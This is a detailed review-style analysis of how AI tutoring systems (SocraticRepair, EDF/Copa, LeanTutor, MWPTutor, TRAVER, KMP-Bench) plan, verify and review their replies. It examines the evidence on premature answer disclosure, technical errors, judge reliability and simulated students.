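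The missing case is easy to supply. Under the student's numbering, the loop would start at the "I" and stop one letter short of the end, at the "o" of "Python". It would count "I" and "love" when it reached the spaces after them, and the final lines of the function would count the unfinished "Pytho". The total would be 3, but the function returned 2, so the student's numbering is wrong. Adding this case turns a plausible explanation into a proof and gives the student a definite prediction to compare with the output.

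The judge correctly rejected the `count_words` trajectory, but its suggested fix was bad. It proposed observing directly that the character at index 1 is a space, which is true only if one counts from 0, and the student denies that counting starts there. A system that sends a judge's comments back to the writing model could therefore replace a gap in the argument with a disclosure.

Al-Hossami and Bunescu call the 76.7% agreement "a very conservative estimate". They point out that the expert marked the judge down for missing terminology errors. One trajectory, for example, used "conditional expression" for any condition after `if`, but in Python the term means the construction `x if C else y`. They argue that such errors barely affect a trajectory's soundness and that a trajectory with them can still lead to a good conversation.

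That is partly fair, since few beginners would be harmed by a loose use of "conditional expression". However, technical accuracy was one of the judge's 11 criteria, so the judge did fail at its task. Al-Hossami and Bunescu also do not say how many of the seven disagreements were about terminology, and the `pop` case plainly was not.

Correcting the terminology would not have made even their example valid. It concerns a student who uses a single = to compare two strings, which Python rejects as a syntax error. After the loose definition, the next steps in the trajectory are that = is for assignment and that it therefore cannot be for comparison. The expert objected that nothing had ruled out = doing both, and the judge missed this too. In a better trajectory, for another program with the same misconception, the reasoning is that Python would accept the line if = could compare values there,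 but Python did not accept it.

### Questions that contain their answers

The most common fault in the teacher turns was revealing information too early. For example, the tutor discussing x + y / 2 gave the value 2.0, then asked the student only to compare it with the program's output. Al-Hossami corrects this by deleting what the tutor revealed and keeping the question.

The trajectory behind this turn suggests a different correction, which is to merge steps 6 and 7. Step 6 already establishes that 4 / 2 equals 2.0. Step 7 adds only that the student's assumption leads to 2.0, which leaves the student almost nothing to infer. A tutor who has to ask a question for step 7 can repeat the answer or jump ahead to the comparison, and this one did both. A reviewer who saw only the conversation would probably reword the question, but one who also had the trajectory could see that step 7 was redundant.

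This disclosure is also milder in context, because the student should have said "2.0" one turn earlier. The judge's criteria allow a tutor to repeat established facts, so whether the turn fails depends on whether step 7 contains a new inference.

None of the 88 turns that people read contained a question about the content of a completely different step. The models could evidently keep their place in the argument, and they failed mostly by saying too much.

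### Students, detours and reviewing time

No real students took part, and the simulated student may have made some questions look better than they are. In one conversation the tutor asks, "What expression is evaluated on line 5?" The simulated student names the expression, substitutes the value of each variable and gives the result. Al-Hossami counts this as a success because the question draws out the complete step. A real student might well just read out line 5, which would be a reasonable answer, and the tutor would have to ask again.

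The evaluation also assumes that the student makes every inference when asked. Al-Hossami and Bunescu acknowledge that real students get stuck and that the instructor may then have to change strategy mid-conversation. They leave this for future work. A trajectory has no branches for students who get stuck, so if a student can't work out why a variable has a certain value, the next step doesn't help, and the tutor has to invent a smaller one that nobody has reviewed.

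Al-Hossami and Bunescu also did not measure whether having the trajectory saves a reviewer time. The step labels might help, but a reviewer with a trajectory also has more to read, and the argument is the difficult part. They read only 30 of the 3,178 trajectories for their analysis of failures, citing the "substantial cognitive effort and time involved". An instructor who knows the student and needs only one conversation has a much smaller job. To find out whether the trajectory helps, researchers could give instructors conversations with known errors, half with the trajectory and half without, and record how many errors they catch and how long they take.

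## SocraticRepair and EDF: tutors that write a plan or decision before each reply

The debugging conversations above are complete before any student sees them. A live tutor has to write each new message to suit the student's last reply. The student may have fixed the program without being able to say why, or may type "idk".

SocraticRepair writes a list of goals before the conversation and consults it at every turn. Evidence-Decision-Feedback (EDF) has no plan for the conversation, but records a teaching decision before each reply. A reviewer can therefore approve at most a set of goals in advance. The tutor decides the rest turn by turn, and people can read those decisions afterwards or have a program check them before each reply is sent.

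### A list of objectives in place of a script

*SocraticRepair*, by researchers at the University of Warwick, describes a Python tutor built on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the model by training it further on examples of the job. In planning mode, it reads the exercise, the buggy program and a correct solution, then writes a plan of three to eight objectives, which cover both what the student should understand and what to repair in the code.

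In tutoring mode, the same model receives the plan, the conversation so far, a record of the objectives the student has demonstrated, and the student's latest code with the result of running it. It then writes a label for the student's last message, a decision on whether that message demonstrated each open objective, and the reply. The label determines the kind of reply, so after "confusion" the tutor should simplify or give a hint, and after "question" it should answer and steer back to the objective.

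The objectives have an order, but the student doesn't have to follow it. If a program has two bugs and the student fixes the later one first, the tutor marks that objective as complete and returns to the earliest one still open. The steps of a debugging trajectory can't be reordered this way because they depend on one another.

The conversation ends only when the student has demonstrated every objective and the code passes all its tests. If a student fixes `square_average` by putting brackets around x + y, but the plan also includes explaining which operation Python does first, the tutor keeps asking. This is useful if the student tried brackets at random, but tedious if they had just forgotten them. In simulated tests in *DICE* (2026), another tutor, SocraticLM, kept guiding a student for three turns after a correct solution. *DICE* also describes a tutor making the opposite mistake and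 congratulating a student on a wrong answer. Requiring evidence for every objective should make false praise rarer, but it may make needless questions more common.

Most of this design comes from ScaffoldLM, a mathematics tutor that Li and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). ScaffoldLM already combined a teaching plan, labels for the learner's state and a record of progress in one fine-tuned model. The Warwick researchers added the student's running code and a stricter rule for marking objectives complete. Under this rule, an objective can stay open even after an answer is labelled "correct", because a student who correctly answers "2.5" has not yet shown that they know why.

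### Most of the model's own plans were wrong

The researchers tested the planner on 53 programs not used in training. It produced usable plans for 52 of them, but 41 of those plans (79%) contained a technical error, even though the planner had been given the correct solution. The researchers also had GPT-4o write plans for the same programs. All 53 of its plans passed a separate verifier, GPT-5.6-luna, 50 at the first attempt and three after one rewrite.

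The counts of 11 good plans for the small model and 53 for GPT-4o seem to come from different checks. The researchers describe the check on the small model's plans only as "inspection" against trusted information about each program, and do not say who or what did it. A language model checked GPT-4o's plans, and a failed plan could get another try. These extra tries explain only three of the passes. The difference in checkers could matter more, since the judge in the previous section approved arguments that an expert rejected. Measuring the true gap would require putting both sets through the same check. GPT-4o's plans are very probably better, though the gap may be smaller than 42 plans.

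A single error makes a whole plan wrong, so the error rate for individual objectives was lower than 79%. If errors were independent and every plan had five objectives, about 27% of objectives would be wrong, which is still far too many to show a student. The model may also have been trained on too few plans. Its training set contained 8,183 tutor turns but only 419 plans, each used twice, so plans made up about 9% of the examples.

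A bad plan can do more damage in a live tutor than in a prepared conversation. If an objective requires the student to fix a line that was already correct, the tutor steers towards that line in every reply, and a student who is right must either appear to agree that it is wrong or leave the conversation unfinished.

Unfortunately, the researchers report no tutoring scores for the small model working from its own plans, although they list this as one of their three test conditions. Those scores would have let us compare the same tutor with good and bad plans. If its replies had been equally accurate with both, the plans could not have influenced them much.

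### The tutor with verified plans against GPT-4o

The main comparison was between the small model and GPT-4o as tutors. The small model tutored from the plans that GPT-4o had written and GPT-5.6-luna had approved. Each tutor held 159 conversations, three for each of the 53 programs.

| Measure | SocraticRepair | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with premature disclosure | 1.88% (24 of 1,276) | 7.43% (59 of 794) |
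| Dialogues with a disclosure | 12.6% | 33.3% |
| Average length in rounds | 8.04 | 4.99 |
| Stepwise scaffolding (0 to 2) | 1.876 | 1.789 |
| Question quality (0 to 2) | 1.626 | 1.446 |
| Technical correctness (0 to 2) | 1.789 | 1.860 |
| Adaptive feedback (0 to 2) | 1.792 | 1.843 |

The four quality scores describe the tutor with verified plans. The researchers do not say which tutor the disclosure and length figures describe, but in their conclusion they attribute the drop in disclosure to the tutor with verified plans, so those figures are probably for it too.

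The fall in disclosure is large, and it holds across whole dialogues even though SocraticRepair's longer conversations gave it more chances to reveal the answer. Disclosure may explain some of the difference in length, because a student who has just been told the answer can finish quickly. The rest could come from careful teaching or needless questioning, and the averages can't distinguish the two.

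SocraticRepair's technical correctness was slightly but significantly lower. This is the more worrying result for anyone who hopes to approve a plan and then let the tutor reply unchecked, because these errors appeared in conversations whose plans had all passed. When making the training dialogues, the researchers had a verifier read each tutor reply and send back the bad ones. They describe no such check on the finished tutor.

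The tutors did not differ significantly on staying on the subject or moving forward, where one would expect a plan to help most. SocraticRepair scored 0.020 higher for progress on programs with three or more bugs, and 0.015 lower on programs with one. The researchers think this is consistent with plans being more useful when there is more to keep track of. That may be right, but these differences are tiny on a two-point scale.

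The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the plan from that of the fine-tuning. The two tutors differ in the underlying model, the training and the record of progress, and the researchers don't say whether GPT-4o had a plan to follow when it tutored. They attribute the lower disclosure to training. It would have helped to run the fine-tuned tutor without a plan, for example, or to give GPT-4o its own plans to teach from.

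GPT-4o was also more than two years old when the work came out in October 2026. The researchers used the much newer GPT-5.6-luna to check plans but did not test it as a tutor, so the comparison is weak evidence that a small fine-tuned model would still do better on disclosure than a current model.

An LLM judge produced all the scores. A third-year computer science student independently scored 40 turns and agreed with the judge fairly well, from 0.66 for adaptive feedback to 0.83 for disclosure, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But at the disclosure rates in the table, 40 random turns would contain only one or two disclosures, so the 0.83 is the least reliable of these figures.

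### Students who are confused on schedule

GPT-5-mini simulated the students. For each student message after the first, the software picked a state at random using fixed probabilities, and the model wrote a message to match. A "receptive" student was correct 40% of the time and incorrect 20%, compared with 25% and 35% for a "persistent" student.

This guarantees that the tutor encounters students who stray from the path, which the simulated student in the debugging trajectories never did. It also means a good question is no more likely than a bad one to produce a correct answer, so the experiment can test how a tutor responds to confusion but not whether the tutor clears it up.

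Reading the student was the easy part. SocraticRepair recognised confusion 98.2% of the time and incorrect answers 91.9% of the time, helped by the fact that a verifier had made sure each message fitted its label. Its replies to confused students nevertheless got its lowest score for adaptive feedback, 1.560 out of 2. A reviewer who saw "confusion" correctly logged beside a turn could not assume that the reply was a good one for a confused student. (GPT-4o did about as badly, with 1.522.)

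Real students would give the tutor messier evidence. *StudentSim* (2026) summarises research in which teachers found simulated students too attentive, too articulate, emotionally flat and inconsistent from turn to turn. Adak and colleagues list "fake confusion" and leaked competence among the hazards of such simulations. Both are plausible here because, at least in the training dialogues, the model playing the student had the correct program in its prompt. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), which uses 2,000 real tutoring conversations, reasonably argues that a system developed on simulated students is hard to trust until someone has thoroughly checked the simulation.

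### A recorded decision before each reply

*Evidence-Decision-Feedback* (Cohn, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor, Copa, that was used with real students. Copa chats with pairs of students as they use blocks of code to simulate moving trucks and drones. Students can build a working simulation in many ways, so a plan written at the start of the lesson would soon be out of date.

Copa consists of four agents, all running on GPT-5. Three of them gather evidence in the background while the pupils work:

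- One looks at recent actions and identifies a strategy, such as systematic tinkering or building without testing.
- One judges how the pair is getting on, for example whether they are debugging or struggling.
- One compares their program with an expert's and retrieves the physics or computing knowledge they seem to lack.

When a pupil sends a message, the fourth agent classifies it, combines it with this evidence and chooses a policy. The policy can be to probe the pupils' understanding, suggest an action, or push them to go further. The agent then writes the reply. Each agent also writes reasons for its output, which the system logs.

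EDF's decisions are more responsive than a plan, but its policy labels are much vaguer. One pair of pupils reported that their truck was not starting at −60 metres, and Copa chose to probe their understanding. It asked what happens if a program sets the starting values after the simulation has begun. This conforms to the policy because it is a question, but it also contains most of the diagnosis. The label doesn't specify the inference the pupils were supposed to make, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether Copa gave too much away. A SocraticRepair objective or a step in a debugging trajectory would at least specify what the student had to work out.

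### Eleven pairs in a Nashville classroom

Cohn and colleagues tried Copa with pupils aged 15 and 16 in a six-week science course at a Nashville high school. They analysed three modelling tasks, which produced 7,017 logged actions and 238 turns of conversation with Copa. The study had no comparison group, and the lead author taught the classes.

The original account gives the sample as 33 pairs. A later paper on the same classroom, *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* (Cohn, Rayala and colleagues, 2026), which renames the agent CoSMoAgent, explains that there were 11 pairs, each observed in three sessions. Thirty-three observations of 11 pairs carry less information than observations of 33 separate pairs would, because a pair that asks for a lot of help in one session will probably do so in the next.

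The main measure was task mastery, the share of the marking criteria that a pair's program met at a given moment. As mastery rose, Copa probed less (a correlation of −0.34), suggested more actions (0.33) and more often pushed pupils further (0.42), which is what its designers wanted. Mastery is part of the evidence Copa receives, so the pattern suggests the evidence influences its decisions. But pupils also ask different things when their program nearly works, which could also explain the pattern. A cleaner test, of the kind Adak and colleagues recommend, would be to change the recorded mastery, keep the pupil's message the same, and see whether Copa chooses another policy.

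Pupils with higher mastery also explained themselves better when Copa probed (correlation 0.40) and asked it for help less often (−0.26). The p-values need some caution because the later paper describes 33 values for each correlation, one per pair and session. With 33 values, a correlation of −0.26 would have a p-value of about 0.14, but the paper reports less than 0.001, so the calculation must have used more data points.

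None of this measures learning, which the later paper examines in two pairs chosen because their gains were similar. One pair sent Copa 48 messages and gained 45% of the marks it had missed on the pre-test. The other sent seven messages and gained 52%. Two pairs are too few to show whether Copa helps, but they show that progress doesn't require heavy use.

Pupils agreed more that Copa's questions made them think about their model (3.88 on a five-point scale) than that Copa understood what they were doing (2.69). When one pair asked how to know where to drop a package, Copa asked what determines how far the package travels. One of them said, "That's not what I asked it at all!" Copa's question was relevant to the physics and fitted its policy, but the pupil still felt ignored.

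### What "interpretable" meant

Cohn and colleagues define interpretability as the extent to which people can use the system's records to trace a reply back through the decision and the evidence to the student's data. They measured each link by comparing real pairs of texts with randomly shuffled pairs.

For the link from data to evidence, 43% of the meaningful words in the activity logs reappeared in the evidence that Copa extracted, compared with 21% for shuffled pairs. For the other links, a small language model converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. Similarity was 0.64 between evidence and decision (0.39 when shuffled) and 0.48 between decision and reply (0.24 when shuffled). All three differences were highly significant.

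So a reply about stopping the truck is usually logged with a decision about stopping the truck, which helps a teacher who wants to look up what happened. But a shared topic isn't enough to make the decision a specification of the reply, because two texts can be about the same thing and call for different actions. Suppose the tutor decides to find out whether the pupils know that a truck needs negative acceleration to stop. The reply "A truck needs negative acceleration to stop" would score very well on similarity, but it would give away what the tutor had decided to ask.

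The researchers call the link from decision to reply "faithfulness", which in this report's terms is a loose measure of conformance. It cannot show that the decision produced the reply, because the same agent writes both after seeing the pupil's message. The researchers did not edit decisions to see whether the replies changed, a test that experiments on other systems have run with rubrics and checklists.

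A high score for the link from evidence to decision also may not show that the background agents' findings about strategy and progress affected the decision. The researchers compared the chosen policy with a summary of the dialogue state, which the fourth agent infers when the pupil writes, and this summary is apparently not the same text as those findings.

Cohn and colleagues checked the logs against screen recordings and conversations and report that the reasoning generally looked sound. They leave a rigorous evaluation with teachers and other users for future work. Adak and colleagues likewise caution that, although separating EDF's stages lets people inspect the teaching policy, it does not guarantee the right action on a given turn.

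The log also covers only what Copa receives, which is typed messages and actions on the screen. During the task with two packages, Copa asked a pair of pupils what affects how far something moves vertically over time. Instead of replying, one pupil told his partner that gravity is how far something moves vertically over time. The researchers know about this misconception because the pupils were wearing microphones. The pair carried out 288 more actions before writing to Copa again, and a teacher who read Copa's evidence for that period would not find the misconception.

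## LeanTutor, MWPTutor and TRAVER: checks made by programs and trained verifiers

Most of the checks described so far relied on a language model's verdict, and the model that judged the debugging trajectories disagreed with an expert on 7 of 30. An ordinary program is more dependable when the property being checked is precise enough to program, as some properties of a plan are.

### What running the code can settle

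In the `square_average` example, the student's function computes z = x + y / 2 and returns z * z. The trajectory contains five main claims about the call with 1 and 3. A reviewer can check these claims by adding a few print statements and running the function.

| Claim in the trajectory | What a run shows | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| x is 1 and y is 3 | Both are right | Nothing |
| A student who adds first expects 2 | (1 + 3) / 2 is 2 | Whether this student adds first |
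| The function returns 6.25 | It does | Nothing |
| z must have been 2.5 or −2.5 | z was 2.5 | Whether the student can work this out from 6.25 |
| This contradicts the expected 2 | 2.5 and 2 differ | Whether the student will blame the right belief |

This check takes almost no extra work, because the system already has the code and the failed test. In the printed example, it would also have caught the wrong numbers in the student's opening line.

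But a run shows only that a statement is true, not that it follows from the earlier steps or that the student would accept it. The flawed `count_words` and `top_k` steps would both pass, because their conclusions are true.

The student's prediction is harder to check, because normal Python divides before it adds. Al-Hossami and Bunescu mention the "misinterpreters" of Kuang-Chen Lu and Shriram Krishnamurthi, which are interpreters programmed to detect particular misconceptions. One that added first would return 4.0 for this test, the value the test requires. That would explain why the student sees nothing wrong with the code. But someone has to program each misconception, and the result would still be 4.0 if the student had misunderstood averages rather than Python.

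Programs are even worse at deciding whether a question gives too much away. The obvious test is to search the question for the answer. At the second step the answer is 2, and the instructor asks, "What does x + y / 2 evaluate to on line 2?" The search would flag this good question because 2 appears in it twice. A search for 2.5 would also miss "Is it halfway between 2 and 3?", even though that question gives the answer away.

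### LeanTutor: checking that a step follows

In mathematics, a program can check whether a step follows. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can verify each step, but few students can write it. Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *LeanTutor*, describe a prototype that accepts proofs in ordinary English. It has three modules:

- The translator turns each sentence of the student's proof into one Lean instruction, adds it to the earlier ones and runs Lean. If Lean reports only that the proof is unfinished, the system accepts the step. It treats any other error as the student's mistake and stops there.
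- The next-step generator removes the faulty step and has a model propose 12 ways to continue. It keeps those that Lean accepts, except any that go round in a circle or use the theorem itself or later ones. It searches up to eight steps ahead for a complete proof.
- The feedback writer receives the translated proof, Lean's error message and the next step. It writes a description of the error, a guiding question and an explicit next step.

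When the search succeeds, the next step is certain to be part of a complete proof. No judge in the earlier sections could guarantee that about a plan. However, the guarantee covers only the Lean text. The student writes and reads English, and nothing checks the translation in either direction.

Patel and colleagues tested the system on 371 proofs of basic facts about natural numbers, such as a + b = b + a. Of these, 75 were reference solutions for the model to consult, 150 were correct test proofs, and 146 were faulty proofs made by deleting a step near the end. The researchers wrote all the English text themselves.

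With a reference solution, GPT-4o-mini faithfully translated 56.8% of individual steps, but only 27 of the 150 correct proofs (18.0%) in full. Without one, it faithfully translated 32.9% of steps and 6.7% of proofs. The success rate for faulty proofs was higher, at 30.1%, but the standard was lower because the translation had to be right only up to the deleted step and then contain something that Lean rejected. A garbled translation of the faulty step therefore counted as a success.

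The reference solution helped partly because the model copied from it. In 51% of its wrong translations, the model used a step from the reference solution instead of the student's own. Accuracy was only 32% when the right translation was not in the reference solution, so the system would have worked worst for students who found their own proofs.

If Lean reports an error, either the student or the translator may have made it, but LeanTutor treats it as the student's. Patel and colleagues report that this was not a big problem in spot checks, but they left badly translated proofs out of their test of the whole system. That test used 21 of the 44 faulty proofs that had passed the translation stage. Graduate students rated the feedback out of 5, with one rater for each proof. LeanTutor's hints scored 3.7 for accuracy, against 3.1 for the same model without Lean, and its explicit next steps scored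 3.7 against 2.8. Its descriptions of the error scored 3.4, the same as without Lean.

So the verified search improved the advice about what to do next, but Lean's error message did not make the explanation of the mistake more accurate. In one case the student had used induction and left out the case of zero. Lean caught the gap, but the feedback told the student that they were doing induction on the wrong form of the variable. The rater gave this 1 out of 5. (GPT-4, as a judge, preferred the feedback written without Lean on almost every measure. The researchers disregarded its ratings because they conflicted with the human ones.)

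### Lean in a linear algebra course

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even by 2025 standards, and a Berkeley team with some of the same members has since built a much better translator. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) studied undergraduates who wrote 137 linear algebra proofs in 23 sessions. Experts found that the system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%).

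Many of the mistranslations of incorrect steps occurred because the system retries until Lean accepts the statement. If a student forgets to transpose a matrix, for example, the sizes may no longer match, and Lean rejects the statement before anyone can try to prove it. In 12 cases, the model corrected the student's mistake while retrying, so Lean could then verify a step that the student never wrote.

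To deal with this, LeanSide translates each Lean statement back into English and shows it beside the student's own step. Students agreed with the experts' verdict on 83% of the mistranslated steps. In 11 rounds of revision, they found their own mistake by noticing that the verified version differed from theirs. Three mistranslations went unnoticed and led to wasted revisions, usually because the step had a green mark and the student was busy with failed steps.

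When the translation was right, the system accepted only one false step, which it had classified as repeating a known fact and so never sent to Lean. It rejected correct steps more often, 40 of the 1,020 that were translated correctly (4%). A proof has many steps, though, and the system reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs.

Some of these students had taken an approach the researchers had not prepared for. To keep the system fast, the researchers had used stronger models to build a library of small proven facts for each problem, and had checked the results by hand. If a student used a true fact outside the library, the system could fail to verify it, and some students concluded that the fact was false.

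Even when the verdict was right, experts found only 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps understandable. The errors Lean reports often concern details much smaller than anything the student would write down. Hints taken from the library were clearer, with 11 of 13 judged understandable. To isolate what Lean contributed, Guo and colleagues hid the student's proof from the model that wrote the messages. A practical tutor could give the model the proof and so explain more. The researchers expect better models to reduce wrong rejections but not to make Lean's errors much easier to understand.

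Formal checking also covers only part of what makes a plan valid for teaching. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) points out that a formally correct proof may convey no insight and that proof assistants give little credit for a promising but incomplete proof.

### MWPTutor: testing each line the tutor writes

LeanTutor verifies the mathematics behind a message but not the message itself. MWPTutor, an earlier system described in *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan, 2024), tests the wording. It keeps the fixed teaching strategy of older, handwritten tutors and uses GPT-4 to supply the content.

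GPT-4 first writes several solutions to a word problem, with one calculation in each step. A program discards any solution with faulty arithmetic or the wrong final answer, so the arithmetic in the remaining plans is correct. The tutor then has four moves for each step. Suppose someone buys two coats, for $200 and $250, and the student needs the total cost:

1. The "pump" asks what the next step should be.
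2. The "hint" asks for the total cost.
3. The "prompt" tells the student to add 200 and 250.
4. The "assertion" gives the answer, 450.

The tutor goes down the list only as far as the student needs. A program checks that the hint and the prompt don't contain 450, that the hint avoids words such as "add" and "sum", and that the assertion does contain 450. If a line fails, GPT-4 writes it again.

Each line belongs to a particular move, so the program can forbid 450 in a hint and require it in an assertion. The test is still crude because it allows a prompt to add 200 and 250, which leaves the student only the arithmetic. That prompt would probably be a leak under Kadir's broader definition.

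Because the moves are fixed, GPT-4 can write every line before the conversation starts. A four-step solution needs 12 lines, three for each step, so a teacher could read them all, although alternative solutions add more. Once the teacher has approved the lines, no new errors can appear in the tutor's wording during the conversation, and a bad line has to be corrected only once. But prepared lines can't respond to what the student has just said. Human raters found almost a third of the 102 hints redundant.

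In the live version, GPT-4 writes the hints and prompts during the conversation, with the last four messages as context. Only 12 of its 88 hints were redundant. The same automatic tests apply, but a teacher can approve only the solution steps in advance, not the wording.

The researchers compared both versions with GPT-4 tutoring freely, using 45 fairly hard problems and a simulated student:

| | Prepared lines | Live lines | GPT-4 alone |
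|---|---|---|---|
| Student eventually gave the right answer | 96% | 100% | 82% |
| Tutor revealed the final answer first | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The live version did best, so the prepared version gave up responsiveness with no measured gain in reliability. The prepared version's advantage is that someone can read everything the tutor might say, which these scores don't measure. The fixed structure clearly helped. Without it, GPT-4 had the correct answer in its prompt but still accepted a wrong answer from the student in all eight of its failures.

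Program checks can also mislead the student. In a problem about chicken feed, the correct answer was 60 cups a day. The student calculated 60 cups per meal, multiplied by three meals and answered 180. The prepared version searched the student's message for 60 and replied, "60 is correct, well done," which praised a wrong answer and gave away the right one. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues decided not to try either version with real students until they had improved it considerably.

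### TRAVER: a verifier trained on results

Text tests require a rule that someone can write down, and nobody has a rule for whether a message will eventually help a student finish a task. TRAVER's verifier learns to predict this from examples. *Training Turn-by-Turn Verifiers for Dialogue Tutoring Agents* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) designed it for programming tasks in which the tutor has the steps of a reference solution and a description of the existing code that the solution depends on.

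Before each reply, the tutor model writes an estimate of which of these things the student already understands. It then writes several candidate replies aimed at the gaps. A separate model, the verifier, scores each candidate from 0 to 1, and the tutor sends the one with the highest score.

The verifier is a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, that the researchers trained on conversations with simulated students. After each conversation, the student wrote the program, and automatic tests showed whether it worked. For turn t of a conversation with T turns, the verifier learns to predict the score

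v_t = max(v_{t−1} + w_t, 0), where w_t = (2o_t − 1) × (1 − v_{t−1}) / (T − t + 1).

The score starts at v₀ = 0, and o_t is 1 if the turn contributes to eventual success and 0 if it does not. If every turn takes its conversation's outcome as o_t, the score in a successful eight-turn conversation rises by one eighth each turn until it reaches 1, while the score in a failed conversation stays at 0. The verifier then estimates the chance of success multiplied by the fraction of the conversation completed.

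With these labels, a false remark in a successful conversation gets the same score as a true one. A reply that gives away part of the solution might also score well, because it helps the student write a working program. The researchers limit this somewhat by letting the simulated student keep only the last 60 words of each tutor message, but 60 words are enough to reveal a key step. A high score is therefore not evidence that a reply is accurate or that it avoids giving away the solution.

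The verifier improved results on its own measure. On 100 tasks, simulated students wrote working programs 21.2% of the time before tutoring, 38.7% after tutoring by plain GPT-4o and 43.7% after tutoring by GPT-4o with TRAVER. Simulated students given all the tutor's information directly reached 51.9%. TRAVER's figure fell to 39.8% without the verifier and to 41.7% without the estimate of the student's knowledge. These drops are not much larger than the spread in the results, so it is uncertain which of the two parts matters more.

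The extra checking also takes computing time. With Llama 3.1 70B as the tutor, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 20 increased success from 35.1% to 39.3%, but meant that most of the text the model wrote never reached the student. Human evaluators rated TRAVER better than plain instructions at taking the initiative in 42.2% of comparisons and worse in 26.7%, with the rest ties, but saw almost no difference in coherence.

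The knowledge estimate would be easy to check in this experiment, because the researchers decided what each simulated student knew. No such record exists for a real student, so the tutor has to infer what the student knows from their answers.

### Writing the diagnosis before the reply

In an earlier experiment, *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (Daheim, Macina and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a correct diagnosis matters to the reply. Models playing the role of students wrote 1,002 solutions to word problems, some correct and some not, and teachers marked the first wrong step in each incorrect one.

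Given a reference solution, GPT-3.5 classified students' solutions as right or wrong with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. A program that compared final answers could do much of this classification. Finding the first wrong step was harder, and the best model, Llama 3 70B, scored only 0.70 even with the reference solution.

The researchers then had a model write a diagnosis and used it in the prompt for the reply. Teachers rated replies in 40 conversations. With GPT-3.5, a written diagnosis raised the share of factually correct replies from 37.5% to 62.5%, and the share that addressed the root of the mistake from 30.0% to 57.5%. An alignment algorithm did almost as well without a prompted judge, at 60.0% and 57.5%. It matched the student's steps to the reference steps by similarity of meaning and listed what was missing or extra. But only 27.5% of the replies based on its output gave the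 student something useful to do next without revealing the full answer, compared with 45.0% for the written diagnosis.

For Llama 3, the quality of the diagnosis seemed to matter a lot. When the diagnosis was correct, 82.1% of replies addressed the root of the mistake and 71.4% were factually correct. When it was incorrect, those figures fell to 41.7% and 33.3%. The percentages imply 28 conversations with a correct diagnosis and 12 with an incorrect one. With GPT-3.5, however, 62.5% of replies were factually correct whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

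Hard problems may explain some of Llama's gap, since they can cause both a bad diagnosis and a bad reply. A better test would give the model both a right and a wrong diagnosis of the same solution. The ratings are also rough, since the teachers agreed with one another only slightly better than chance and rated just 45% of replies by human teachers as factually correct.

Llama's replies were slightly less likely to give the student a useful next step when the diagnosis was right (6 of 28 replies, or 21.4%) than when it was wrong (3 of 12, or 25.0%). Daheim and colleagues suggest that the model was telling students more of the solution, which would be a real drawback of a good diagnosis. But with so few replies, the difference could easily be chance.

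## KMP-Bench and LearnLM: people reviewing outlines and people reviewing messages

Programs can check arithmetic and proofs, but someone still has to judge whether a lesson runs in a sensible order or a student has had enough questions. Developers who hire people to do this must decide what to show them. For the benchmark KMP-Bench, reviewers read only outlines, and a model wrote the dialogues afterwards. In a British trial of Google's LearnLM, tutors read every message before it reached a student, but had no outline to compare it with.

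### Reviewing 5,910 outlines

*From Solver to Tutor* introduced KMP-Bench in March 2026 to test AI maths tutors on material for children up to about 14. The researchers cut off a dialogue just before a tutor turn, have the AI tutor write that turn, and compare its version with the original. This required thousands of tutoring dialogues.

For about 6,000 maths problems, models prepared follow-up questions, wrong solutions with corrections, practice problems, and answers to likely points of confusion. Several models then tried to solve each follow-up question, and the researchers kept only the questions that most of the models got right. Next, a model arranged some of this material into a "dialogue flow", an outline with a student profile, a learning objective and one planned action per turn. For each tutor action, the flow listed the material to use and one or two teaching principles, such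 as questioning, explanation or practice.

Five doctoral students in computer science reviewed all 5,910 flows. They discarded a flow if it referred to material that did not exist, or if its order made no sense, for example because a follow-up question came before the student had solved the main problem. They also cut off endings where the tutor and student only exchanged thanks and goodbyes. They discarded 451 flows (7.6%) and kept 5,459. The researchers do not report how many flows the reviewers shortened. The reviewers' instructions were to discard or shorten bad flows, not to rewrite weak steps or add missing ones.

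Each reviewer spent about 20 hours, or about one minute per flow if only one person read each flow. A finished dialogue has about 750 words, based on the average number of turns and their average length, so just reading it would take about three minutes. This suggests that outlines save time, but the reviewers were also answering easier questions. They could not judge whether the tutor's wording gave too much away, because the tutor's messages had not been written yet.

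### After the reviewers approved a flow

A second model turned each approved flow into a dialogue. Its prompt told it to refine the flow first, then keep the order of the turns and the intent of each action, so the dialogue followed a revised flow that no person had approved. The researchers describe no later check of the dialogues against the approved flows. The final benchmark has about 4,600 dialogues. A model also filtered out examples with little value for testing, which may explain some of the drop from 5,459.

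The benchmark's results show how much can go wrong between a sound plan and a reply. The tutors under test received instructions that named the teaching principle for the turn, so they were also writing from something like a step in an outline. The researchers sorted 676 replies by DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, that had lost to the original turn:

| What was wrong with the reply | Share |
|---|---|
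| Too much help or too little | 32.5% |
| A different action from the one requested | 25.8% |
| A vague question in place of the requested action | 23.4% |
| Unsuitable problem, example or method | 11.0% |
| Factual error | 4.8% |
| Generic or robotic reply | 2.4% |

About half of these replies did not conform to the instructions, which a check of the outline can't catch.

Reviewing outlines can't catch most disclosures either. In one example, a student asked for a harder problem on the order of operations, and the tutor's instructions were to set a challenge. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a suitable problem, but then listed the order in which to do the operations and added that the answer was a whole number between 0 and 10. A reviewer who saw only the outline, "sets a harder problem", would have been right to approve it.

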